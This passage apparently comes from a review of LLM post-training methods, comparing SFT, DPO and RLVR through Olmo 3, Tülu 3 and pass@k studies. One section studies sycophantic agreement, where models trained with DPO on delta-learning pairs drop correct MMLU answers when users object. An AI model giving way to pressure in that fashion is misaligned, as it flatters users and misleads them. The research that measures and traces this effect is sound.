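Synthetic data made a larger difference. Karouzos and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write news summaries, then trained models to prefer these to the human references. SFT, DPO, KTO, ORPO and GRPO all scored between 78% and 84% on news. When they repeated SFT and DPO with synthetic summaries of Reddit posts, the models scored only 44% and 63% on news, respectively, so most of the gain came from training on data from the right domain.

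These high scores partly reflect how the test works. The training teaches a model to prefer the larger model's summaries to human references, and the judge then compares the trained model's summaries with human references. In a check of 200 pairs, the judge had preferred the synthetic summary 96.5% of the time. The trained models' summaries also became repetitive. About 10% followed one template, which opened with "The article discusses" and then gave what the author argued or recommended, compared with 0.2% of the human references. DPO's score for variation in meaning across 16 summaries of the same article fell from 0.24 with Reddit data to 0.07 with synthetic data. The judge saw one summary at a time, so its scores could not reflect the repetition.

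The judge also missed some differences in a second experiment, where models trained on answers from an engineering forum answered questions about cooking. Win rates in the two domains were similar for most methods. When the researchers told the judge to consider whether an answer suited a cooking forum, the win rate of DPO trained on engineering answers fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, and that of DPO trained on synthetic cooking answers rose from 75.5% to 79.0%. The judge's standard verdicts are also somewhat uncertain, since human raters agreed with them on 62% to 80% of the answers, about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

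The third experiment trained the models on requests about cybercrime and tested them on requests about violence. An automatic filter checked for unsafe answers, so a harmless but useless answer counted as safe. With synthetic safety data about violence, OLMo gave safe answers to 95.6% of the requests about violence after SFT. KTO and ORPO kept the figure above 95%, but DPO lowered it to 63.1%. Llama stayed above 95% after the same DPO training.

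## Open models scored after each training stage

Comparisons of alignment methods usually train one starting checkpoint in several ways. Developers of finished models tend to apply the methods in sequence instead, often SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Scoring the checkpoint after each stage shows whether a model still improves after thorough SFT, but it doesn't show which method is better, because each stage uses different data and starts from a different model.

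Few developers publish checkpoints from each training stage. The Allen Institute for AI published them for Tülu 3 (2024) and its OLMo models, and a few others have followed. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a 16-billion-parameter model whose checkpoints from each stage are public.

### Tülu 3 and OLMo 2

Tülu 3 trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested the three 8B checkpoints on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. The model scored 57.6% after SFT, 57.5% after DPO and 57.8% after RLVR. These differences are too small to distinguish the checkpoints, since two models at this level must differ by about 1.2 points.

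OLMo 2 went through the same three stages, but started from the institute's own base models. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested the 7B checkpoints on recalling information from the prompt, with 400 trials each. The base model failed 194 times and the SFT model 58 times. Failures fell only to 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR, a drop within the range of random variation.

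The later stages had little to do with either test, which may explain why both results look like a ceiling that SFT had already reached. OLMo 2's RLVR, for example, used only mathematics problems. Training on an unrelated task can even reduce recall. In a separate run that applied GRPO on code directly to an Olmo 3 base model, recall at one difficulty setting fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps.

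### What each stage added to Olmo 3

The successor's results are more complete because its developers scored every stage on the same wide set of benchmarks. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of model, each available with 7 or 32 billion parameters. The Think models write out long reasoning before answering, while the Instruct models answer directly. Both kinds went through SFT, DPO and then a version of GRPO without a KL penalty. For GRPO, programs check answers to mathematics and coding problems and whether the model has followed instructions, and an LLM judge scores general chat.

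After the first release, the developers extended the 32B Think model's reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300. The table gives scores for the 32B models in percent. PopQA contains short factual questions, LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and IFBench contains instructions with types of constraints that did not appear in training.

| Benchmark | Think: SFT | DPO | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps | Instruct: SFT | DPO | RL |
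|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| PopQA (knowledge) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| MATH | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| HumanEvalPlus (code) | 90.0 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 91.5 | 80.8 | 85.7 | 86.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
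| IFEval (instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

The later stages added little to the Think model's knowledge. Its MMLU score stayed within 0.2 points until the longer reinforcement learning, which added 1.0. Its MATH score also hardly moved, but it was already above 95% after SFT, so the test was saturated. On the harder AIME problems, it gained 11.9 points after SFT. This is a difference of about three or four of the 30 problems, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

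The Think model's largest gain came on IFBench, where reinforcement learning raised the score from 34.4% to 68.1%. More than half of this gain came after step 750. Ettinger and colleagues stopped at step 2,300 because they lacked computing power, and they write that performance had not fully saturated. A reader who saw only the scores after SFT and DPO would have concluded that the model had stopped improving at following instructions.

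Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can hide large changes in chat scores. DPO raised the Think model's AlpacaEval score by 9.5 points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by the same amount, back to its level after SFT. These changes are too large to be explained by variation between runs. Ettinger and colleagues tested models three times each and found that AlpacaEval scores had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, compared with 0.2 for MMLU.

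For the Instruct model, DPO and reinforcement learning together raised the AIME 2025 score from 8.2% to 57.9%. Ettinger and colleagues trained the Instruct models from the Think models' SFT checkpoints. At 7B, the Think checkpoint scored 57.6% on AIME 2025. The score fell to 7.2% after SFT on direct answers, then rose to 20.4% after DPO and 32.5% after reinforcement learning. SFT had therefore taught the model to answer in a way that works poorly for difficult mathematics, and the low score after SFT does not mean that the model lacked the ability. Some of the later gain may come from longer answers, since Ettinger and colleagues note that AIME scores rise with answer length.

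All of these gains may be a little too large, because the developers chose settings and checkpoints partly by their scores on the same benchmarks. The stages also differ in both data and method. The 34.6 points that reinforcement learning added to the Instruct model on AIME therefore don't show that reinforcement learning teaches mathematics better than DPO.

Scores also depended on *midtraining*, a short stage between pretraining and SFT. It used 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and reasoning, and raised the 7B base model's average on mathematics benchmarks from 23.5% to 59.8%. But a comparison with OLMo 2 suggests that the base model doesn't fully explain the final scores. OLMo 2's 32B base model averaged 53.9% on mathematics, and the newer 32B base model averaged 61.4%. After all the later stages, their Instruct versions scored 49.2% and 93.4% on MATH. The second gap is about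 six times as large as the first, although the two aren't directly comparable because the tests differ.

### Reports from 2026

*EngGPT2* (2026), the report on another open model, gives scores after midtraining, SFT and a stage of anchored preference optimisation (APO). The preference stage improved even a knowledge test, MMLU-Pro, which is a harder version of MMLU that requires more reasoning. The MMLU-Pro score went from 50.4% after midtraining to 50.7% after SFT and 57.3% after APO, while AIME 2026 went from 47% to 53% and then to 70%. APO added more than SFT on both tests, but MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, gained 6.4 points from SFT and only 2.3 from APO.

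In *Rufus-Air* (2026), seven stages of reinforcement learning follow SFT, and the developers describe SFT as setting the floor for them, not the ceiling. For the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which has 375 billion parameters, the developers instead applied SFT after reinforcement learning. In that order, SFT can't set either the starting point or the limit for reinforcement learning.

### Delta learning

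The clearest evidence on whether SFT sets a ceiling comes from how Ettinger and colleagues built their preference data. They used *delta learning*, an idea from a 2025 paper by Scott Geng and colleagues. It is based on the view that the difference in quality between the two answers in a pair, the "delta", matters more than how good either answer is.

The developers collected 200,000 prompts to build the data for the Think models. For each prompt, Qwen3 32B, a fairly strong model, wrote the preferred answer, and Qwen3 0.6B, a much weaker one, wrote the rejected answer. Nobody compared the two answers, because the label depends only on which model wrote them. The developers filtered the preferred answers but left mistakes in the rejected ones, since a wrong answer may provide a useful contrast. They then trained the SFT model on the pairs with DPO.

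As an alternative, they also tried continuing SFT on the preferred answers alone. The table compares the two approaches on a development version of the 7B model, then shows the effect of adding 1,000 steps of RLVR to the final SFT model. The first column of scores averages ten benchmarks, four of which appear in the other columns.

| Training | Average | MMLU | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
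|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, development version | 70.3 | 76.1 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| SFT, then more SFT on preferred answers | 64.5 | 72.6 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| SFT, then DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 75.5 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |
| SFT, final version | 70.1 | 74.9 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 74.8 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT, then RLVR | 71.9 | 77.4 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
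| SFT, then DPO and RLVR | 74.1 | 77.9 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

Further SFT on the preferred answers lowered the score on all ten benchmarks. DPO raised the average by 2.6 points, although it added only worse answers to the same data.

The mathematics of DPO explains how this can happen. Blank and colleagues point out that when one model writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the labels is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. Putting this reward into the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective gives

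$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{strong}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{weak}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where p_strong and p_weak are the probabilities that the stronger and weaker models give to answer y.

Suppose that the SFT model checks its work in 70% of its answers, the stronger model in 60% and the weaker one in 10%. Imitating the stronger model lowers the SFT model's figure from 70% towards 60%. DPO with β at 1 multiplies the weight of answers with a check by 0.6/0.1 = 6 and that of answers without one by 0.4/0.9 = 0.44. The weights become 4.2 and 0.13, so the model would check its work about 97% of the time. A model trained with DPO can therefore check its work more often than either of the models that wrote its training data. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but it moves the model in the same direction.

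Ettinger and colleagues suspect that further SFT failed because Qwen3 32B's answers were weaker than those in the earlier SFT data. Yet Qwen3 32B averages 83.2% on these ten benchmarks, almost 13 points higher than the model being trained. A different style or mix of prompts could also explain the decline.

Running DPO before RLVR also raised the final average from 71.9% to 74.1%. The evidence for this is weaker, because each score comes from a single evaluation run. About a third of the lead comes from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that had the noisiest scores in the suite. On tasks that RLVR trained directly, the model without DPO often caught up. DPO alone and RLVR alone had averages within a point of each other, but DPO was 4.4 points better on LiveCodeBench and RLVR was 6.9 points better on IFEval.

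These results contradict the claim that SFT sets a ceiling on later training. The developers write that the model had nearly saturated on learning by imitation, but that is true at most of imitating answers like these. The same checkpoint improved when the training signal changed. With up to 32 attempts per problem, the DPO model also solved more AIME problems than the SFT model, so DPO did more than make the SFT model's occasional successes more frequent. Whether RLVR can do the same is disputed.

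For the Instruct models, the developers varied the preference pairs and kept DPO fixed. Some pairs came from an older procedure, in which GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of models. The scores are averages over nine benchmarks.

| Preference data for the 7B Instruct model | Average |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2's preference data | 55.5 |
| GPT-judged pairs from newer models | 55.4 |
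| The same, with weak models always in the pool | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer as the rejected one | 57.4 |
| Delta-learning pairs | 57.6 |
| Delta-learning and GPT-judged pairs | 60.4 |

Replacing the older models in the pool with better ones did not help at first, probably because even the rejected answers were now good. Making the rejected answers worse raised the score by 2 points, and combining both kinds of pair added another 3. Changing the pairs was enough to raise the score, as in Djuhera and colleagues' comparison of datasets.

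Scores on AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, stopped improving at about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on AIME 2024 were still rising at that point. No single amount of data is therefore best for every benchmark.

### Sycophantic agreement after each stage

The same pipeline gives different results when the test measures behaviour under pressure. Blank and colleagues studied *sycophantic agreement*, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. They asked the 7B Instruct checkpoints multiple-choice questions from MMLU, then challenged each answer with one of 11 replies, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that a textbook says otherwise. They used 1,000 questions that all 49 models in the study had answered correctly at first. The rate of sycophantic agreement is how often the model switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all cases.

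It rose from 12.5% after SFT to 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after RLVR. Over the same three checkpoints, the MMLU score rose from 56.3% to 57.5% and then 58.0%. Some of that small gain came from answer format, because the scoring program could not find an answer in 1.9% of the SFT model's replies, compared with 0.3% after DPO.

To trace the cause, Blank and colleagues retrained the SFT checkpoint on parts of the preference data. The full set has 125,000 delta-learning pairs, 125,000 GPT-judged pairs and 10,000 longer conversations. They also tried other preference losses on the full set. The table's last column gives the share of replies to a challenge that contained no readable answer. The rates exclude these replies.

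| Training after SFT | MMLU | Sycophantic agreement | No readable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 12.5 | 1.8 |
| DPO, all data | 57.5 | 31.6 | 6.1 |
| DPO, GPT-judged pairs only | 57.2 | 21.1 | 1.9 |
| DPO, delta-learning pairs only | 57.7 | 38.1 | 10.2 |
| DPO, delta-learning pairs reversed | 39.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| SFT on preferred answers | 58.0 | 21.3 | 0.0 |
| APO-Zero | 57.8 | 32.4 | 10.7 |
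| KTO | 58.2 | 33.6 | 13.9 |
| SimPO | 57.5 | 39.2 | 7.4 |
| IPO | 57.1 | 42.4 | 27.2 |
| ORPO | 56.3 | 44.1 | 0.1 |

The delta-learning pairs were mainly responsible for the sycophancy. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the preferred answers, gave in 13.6% of the time, while Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones, gave in only 0.6% of the time. DPO amplifies any differences between the two models, including unwanted ones, so the trained model could end up far more sycophantic than Qwen3 32B. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels, sycophancy almost vanished, but the model also learned to prefer Qwen3 0.6B's answers, and its MMLU score fell by 17 points.

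A stronger model differs from a weaker one in many ways, so the link could come from general ability instead of sycophancy. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. The OLMo 2 pair helps separate the two explanations because its smaller model is more sycophantic. Training a model to prefer the smaller model's answers produced a sycophancy rate of 17.9%, compared with 11.9% for training it to prefer the larger model's. The effect is small, but it follows the writers' sycophancy rather than their ability.

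Reading through the data would not reveal the problem. Only 11 of the 260,000 pairs involve a user correcting a fact, and none of these rewards the model for giving up a correct answer. An LLM judge rated 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected answers as agreeing with the user. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible, but the sycophancy remained. Training on a random 75,000 of the delta-learning pairs was enough to produce a sycophancy rate of 31%.

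The preference losses differ by up to 12.5 points on sycophancy and 1.9 on MMLU. The sycophancy scores do not establish a ranking, because IPO's models often gave no readable answer after a challenge and ORPO used a learning rate eight times that of DPO. If all of those IPO replies had kept the original answer, its sycophancy rate would be about 31% instead of 42%. It is safer to conclude that all these losses raised sycophancy well above the SFT model's level. A seventh variant, APO-Down, also did so, but half of its replies were unreadable.

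DPO does not have this effect with every dataset. In Tülu 3, whose preference pairs were all judged by GPT, the rate fell from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0% after DPO and 5.3% after RLVR. When Blank and colleagues retrained Tülu 3's SFT model with DPO on delta-learning answers to the same prompts, the rate rose to 27.0%. The retrained model scored 58.5% on MMLU and the original DPO model scored 57.5%, so a developer choosing by MMLU would have picked the more sycophantic model.

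The size of the increase depends on the wording of the challenge. The researchers also tried six challenges that name a specific wrong answer, such as "But isn't the answer B?". The SFT model gave way to these in 97.5% of cases, the DPO model in 96.7% and the final model in 94.5%. With rates this close to 100%, these challenges leave little room for differences between the training stages to show. Averaged over all 17 challenges, the rate rose from 42.5% to 54.6% with DPO, a clear increase but not a doubling. All the tests used multiple-choice questions and forced the model to reply with a single letter, so they may not predict how often it gives way in ordinary conversation.

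### A statistics model

Olmo 3's developers had the resources to tune each stage. In *StatLLaMA*, Zeng and Huang (2026) built a small model for statistics on a tighter budget. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and scored it after each training stage on 287 multiple-choice questions from practice tests for AP Statistics, an introductory college-level course. They also tested it on GSM8K and ARC, a school science test, to see whether it lost general ability.

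The starting checkpoint had a large effect. Training the base model on statistics texts, followed by SFT and DPO, raised its AP Statistics score from 26.1% to 26.5%. Guessing among the five options would give 20%. Meta's instruction-tuned version started at 37.6% and reached at most 41.5% after further training. The table shows some of the results from runs that started with the instruction-tuned model. Versions A and B, which Zeng and Huang call v2 and v3.4, used different mixtures of SFT data.

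| Model | AP Statistics | GSM8K | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 37.6 | 64.4 | 43.6 |
| SFT, version A | 39.7 | 58.5 | 40.4 |
| Version A, then DPO | 40.1 | 57.9 | 40.3 |
| Version A, then GRPO (three settings) | 40.1–40.4 | 54.0–57.2 | 35.3–39.9 |
| SFT, version B | 41.1 | 54.6 | 40.6 |
| Version B, then DPO | 41.5 | 59.0 | 41.8 |

The AP Statistics test can't separate these methods. Each question is worth 0.35 points, and two models scoring near 40% can be told apart only if they differ by about 8 points. After version A, DPO and two of the GRPO settings each got 115 questions right, and the third GRPO setting got 116. The best result is 11 questions higher than that of Meta's model.

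GSM8K is large enough to show some changes. SFT lowered the score by 6 to 10 points in these two versions, and DPO after version B recovered 4.4 of them, slightly more than the 3.8 that noise could explain. Zeng and Huang conclude that DPO is more reliable than GRPO, but they never ran GRPO after version B, where DPO helped most. After version A, DPO scored 3.9 points higher on GSM8K than the weakest GRPO setting, barely more than noise could explain, and less than a point higher than the best one. They also used different training data for the two methods and lacked the resources to repeat the runs.

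The clearest difference is on ARC, where one GRPO setting scored 5 points below DPO. Zeng and Huang list the test as the easy set, with 2,357 questions, but their percentages match whole numbers of correct answers out of 1,172, the size of the harder ARC-Challenge set. If they used ARC-Challenge, two models must differ by about 4 points for the test to distinguish them, so the 5-point gap is only just large enough.

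### How far each stage moves the weights

Training stages after SFT change a model's weights very little. This might be expected if SFT had already fixed most of the model's behaviour, but small changes in weights can have large effects. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) measured the size of the change at each stage in Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and other open models by treating the weight change as a single vector and dividing its length by that of the original weights.

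| Stage | Relative size of weight change | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Stretches of pretraining | 37–38% | 0.8–0.95 |
| SFT | 15–16% | 5.4–5.7 |
| RLVR from a base model | 0.06–0.15% | 388–1,508 |
| RLVR after DPO | – | 410–665 |
| DPO | about 0.01–0.1% | 378–22,570 |

SFT therefore moved the weights at least 150 times as far as DPO did. *Leverage* measures how much a weight change of a given size affects the model's output. Shiromani takes a small step in the direction of the weight change and calculates the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after it. Leverage is this divergence divided by the divergence for a random step of the same size. A leverage of 1 means that a step in the training direction affects the output no more than a random step does.

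By this measure, DPO changed the output far more than SFT did per unit of weight change, but probably less in total. For small steps, the KL divergence grows with the square of the weight change, so the total effect can be estimated as the leverage times the squared relative change. For SFT this is about 5.5 × 0.155², or 0.13. For Olmo 3's DPO stages, with leverage between 3,304 and 6,165 and a weight change of at most about 0.1%, it is no more than about 0.006. The estimate is crude because SFT's 15% change is not a small step and the random baseline differs between checkpoints.

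A smaller change in output can still greatly change the result of a particular test. DPO moved Olmo 3's weights by about a thousandth or less, but at 7B it raised the Instruct model's AIME 2025 score from 7.2% to 20.4% and more than doubled its sycophancy under the 11 standard challenges. Shiromani averaged output changes over ordinary web, chat, mathematics and code text, which gives little weight to the few tokens that decide whether an answer is right.

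Shiromani also repeated the DPO stage of OLMo 2's 1B model twice, with the data in different orders. In both runs, the distance the weights moved was within 1% of the released model's, and the leverage was within 4%, so the change is not random drift, even though it is small. In shorter runs, switching from OLMo 2's version of the DPO loss, which divides by answer length, to the standard one cut the leverage by a factor of 5.5 to 7.3. Replacing the preference data cut it by a factor of only 1.8. On benchmarks, however, different losses often score alike once tuned, while new data can add several points, so leverage can't replace a test of what the model can do.

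## Whether reinforcement learning solves problems the base model cannot

In the Olmo 3 experiments, DPO increased the number of AIME problems that a model could solve within 32 attempts. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can do the same, or whether it only makes a model more reliable on problems that the base model could already solve occasionally. Testing this requires a score that allows many attempts at each problem.

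### Success over many attempts

*Pass@k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Pass@k is the average of this chance over all problems, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers sample n answers to each problem, count the c correct ones and calculate

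$$\widehat{\mathrm{pass@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of k answers, drawn from the n, that contain no correct answer. If one of four answers is right, three of the six possible pairs contain no right answer, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%. Substituting c/n for p would give 44%, and estimates made this way are too low on average. The estimator above is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated samples is correct, but a single estimate can still be noisy. When k equals n, the estimate for a problem is 100% if any answer is correct, even by luck, and 0% otherwise.

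Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on a test, and reinforcement learning raises that chance to 60% on half of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% |
| 8 | 15% | 50% |
| 32 | 48% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 128 | 92% | 50% |

The trained model solves its half of the problems within a few attempts and never solves the other half, however many attempts it gets. The base model has a small chance on every problem, so it keeps solving more of them with more attempts and overtakes the trained model at 35. A benchmark with one attempt per problem can't show this, because a model with a 30% chance on every problem would get the same score as the trained model, yet would solve practically all the problems within 128 attempts.

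### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Much of the debate goes back to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025), which compared models before and after RLVR. For mathematics, the team compared the base versions of Qwen 2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B) and Llama 3.1 8B with versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. They also tested Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, which had especially good results on AIME 2024, and ran similar comparisons on code and on mathematics problems with pictures. They sampled up to 128 answers per problem on most of the mathematics benchmarks and up to 1,024 on the hardest ones.

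The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of 272 university-level problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the trained models Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B led by nearly 30 points at one attempt but also eventually fell behind.

Few problems in the paper's lists were solved only after training. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a range of LiveCodeBench problems for which the paper lists results, the starting checkpoint solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the checkpoint had not solved.

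Yue and colleagues also calculated how much probability the base model assigns to the trained model's answers. These answers resembled the ones the base model was most likely to write, which suggests that training had selected from solutions the base model could already produce. But this check covered only two AIME problems, with 16 answers each from the base and trained models.

*Distillation*, which trains one model on another's answers, had a different effect. When DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long solutions by its much stronger R1 model, the resulting model beat the original at every number of attempts. Later training can therefore extend what a base model can solve, even if these RLVR runs did not.

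### Six algorithms with room to improve

In a controlled comparison, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six reinforcement learning algorithms on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems. Besides PPO and GRPO, they used ReMax, RLOO and Reinforce++, which have no value function, and DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps sampling until it has enough groups with both right and wrong answers. The table below gives percentages for runs without a KL penalty on 821 held-out Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, a 500-problem sample of MATH.

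| Model | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 73.5 | 96.6 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 96.4 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
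| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Two models scoring near 68% on 821 problems must differ by about 4.5 points to be distinguishable. Leaving aside the two longer GRPO runs, we therefore can't use the pass@256 scores to distinguish the algorithms from one another or from the base model. Reinforce++ scored slightly higher than the base model on both tests. MATH500 is close to saturated at 256 attempts.

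Yue and colleagues treat the base model's pass@256 as an upper limit for one-attempt accuracy. On the new Omni-MATH problems that limit is 69.1%, and the six algorithms scored between 23.8% and 28.1%. All six were at least 41 points below the limit, so reaching it can't be the reason their scores were similar. A simpler explanation is that they started from the same model, learned from the same problems and the same kind of reward, and differed mainly in how they turned rewards into updates.

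Longer GRPO training, from step 150 to step 450, reduced pass@256 on the new problems to 63.9%, which is 5.2 points below the base model. Over the same steps, the one-attempt score rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems but only from 25.1% to 28.3% on the new ones. By step 450, training had gone through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times.

Sampling 32 answers per problem instead of 8 during training raised pass@128 slightly. Adding a weak KL penalty lowered it considerably, even though the penalty is meant to keep the trained model close to the base model. Yue and colleagues also raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's. This helped a little, but the base model still led at high k, so a loss of randomness explains only part of the decline.

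### Problems that give GRPO nothing to learn from

GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong, because their advantages are all zero. If a model solves a problem 0.1% of the time, only about 0.8% of groups of eight contain a right answer. Training on the problem 20 times would give only a 15% chance of sampling one, assuming that the success rate stayed the same. In a test with 1,024 attempts, the same model would have a 64% chance of solving the problem. Pass@k with a large k can therefore count a problem as solved by the base model even though GRPO would probably never sample a right answer to it.

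GRPO strongly reinforces a success when one appears, but successes are rare. A single right answer in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.65, and each wrong one gets −0.38.

A missing training signal explains why GRPO fails to improve on a problem, but not why a model would lose a solution it had. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, points out that the exact optimum with a KL penalty would make every correct answer more likely, even rare ones. The lost solutions must therefore result from training with limited samples. In Zhou's account, updates from easier problems change parameters that all problems share, which can make a rare solution disappear before training has sampled it often enough to reinforce it. The most vulnerable problems would be those that the base model solves in less than 10% of attempts but has a good chance of solving at least once in 256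 attempts.

Zhou tested this with a modified version of GRPO that first gives a frozen copy of the base model eight attempts at each problem. If all eight fail, training on that problem only penalises drift from the base model. Across three seeds, this version beat ordinary GRPO on new Omni-MATH problems, with one attempt and with many. Ordinary GRPO stopped solving problems that the base model rarely solved, as the account predicts.

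### New solutions and lost ones

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute diversity collapse to too much training on problems the model already solves. Once a model gets one answer in eight right on a problem, its chance of solving it within 256 attempts (pass@256) is already close to 100%. More training on that problem can raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256, and it may make the model worse at other problems.

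Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on MATH for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. By the end, it solved 64% of the training problems in at least seven of eight attempts, up from 16%. Between epochs 5 and 20, its average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench, a set of 675 competition problems, rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues also followed individual problems. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost a larger number that the base model had solved. A falling pass@256 can therefore hide new successes. Some of these changes are due to chance. If a model's success rate stays the same and two batches of 256 attempts produce one right answer between them, that answer is equally likely to be in either batch, so going from no successes to one is not evidence of learning. Five successes in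 the second batch and none in the first would be fairly good evidence, since chance would put all five there only about 3% of the time. The same caution applies to the four AIME problems that Yue and colleagues' trained model lost.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight answers were wrong. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so it would have provided no learning signal on these problems. Chen and colleagues skipped this subtraction and gave wrong answers a reward of −1, so each update made the sampled wrong answers less likely and left more probability for other answers. The missing signal therefore comes from how GRPO calculates advantages, and other forms of reinforcement learning can avoid it.

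The researchers turned this into a method that gives the most weight to problems with no successes and skips those solved in at least four of eight attempts. The table compares it with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm that treats all problems alike.

| Benchmark | Base pass@1 | Selective pass@1 | Base pass@256 | REINFORCE pass@256 | Selective pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
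| MATH500 | 64.5 | 75.6 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 37.1 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| Minerva | 24.4 | 37.1 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

The selective method raised one-attempt accuracy without the usual loss at 256 attempts. The evidence that it solves more problems than the base model is weaker. Its 10-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to three problems, and on the other three tests it gained at most 0.4 points. Each method was trained only once.

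### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A test that checks only final answers also gives credit for lucky guesses. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) raises this objection for all tasks with numeric answers and proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the model's answers are right. In the earlier example, raising τ from 1% to 10% would lower the base model's score from 100% to zero and leave the trained model's at 50%. Which model solves more problems therefore depends on how often a model must be right for a problem to count as solved.

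In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B, which other researchers had trained from it. They counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the steps leading to it were correct. An 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek judged each solution several times.

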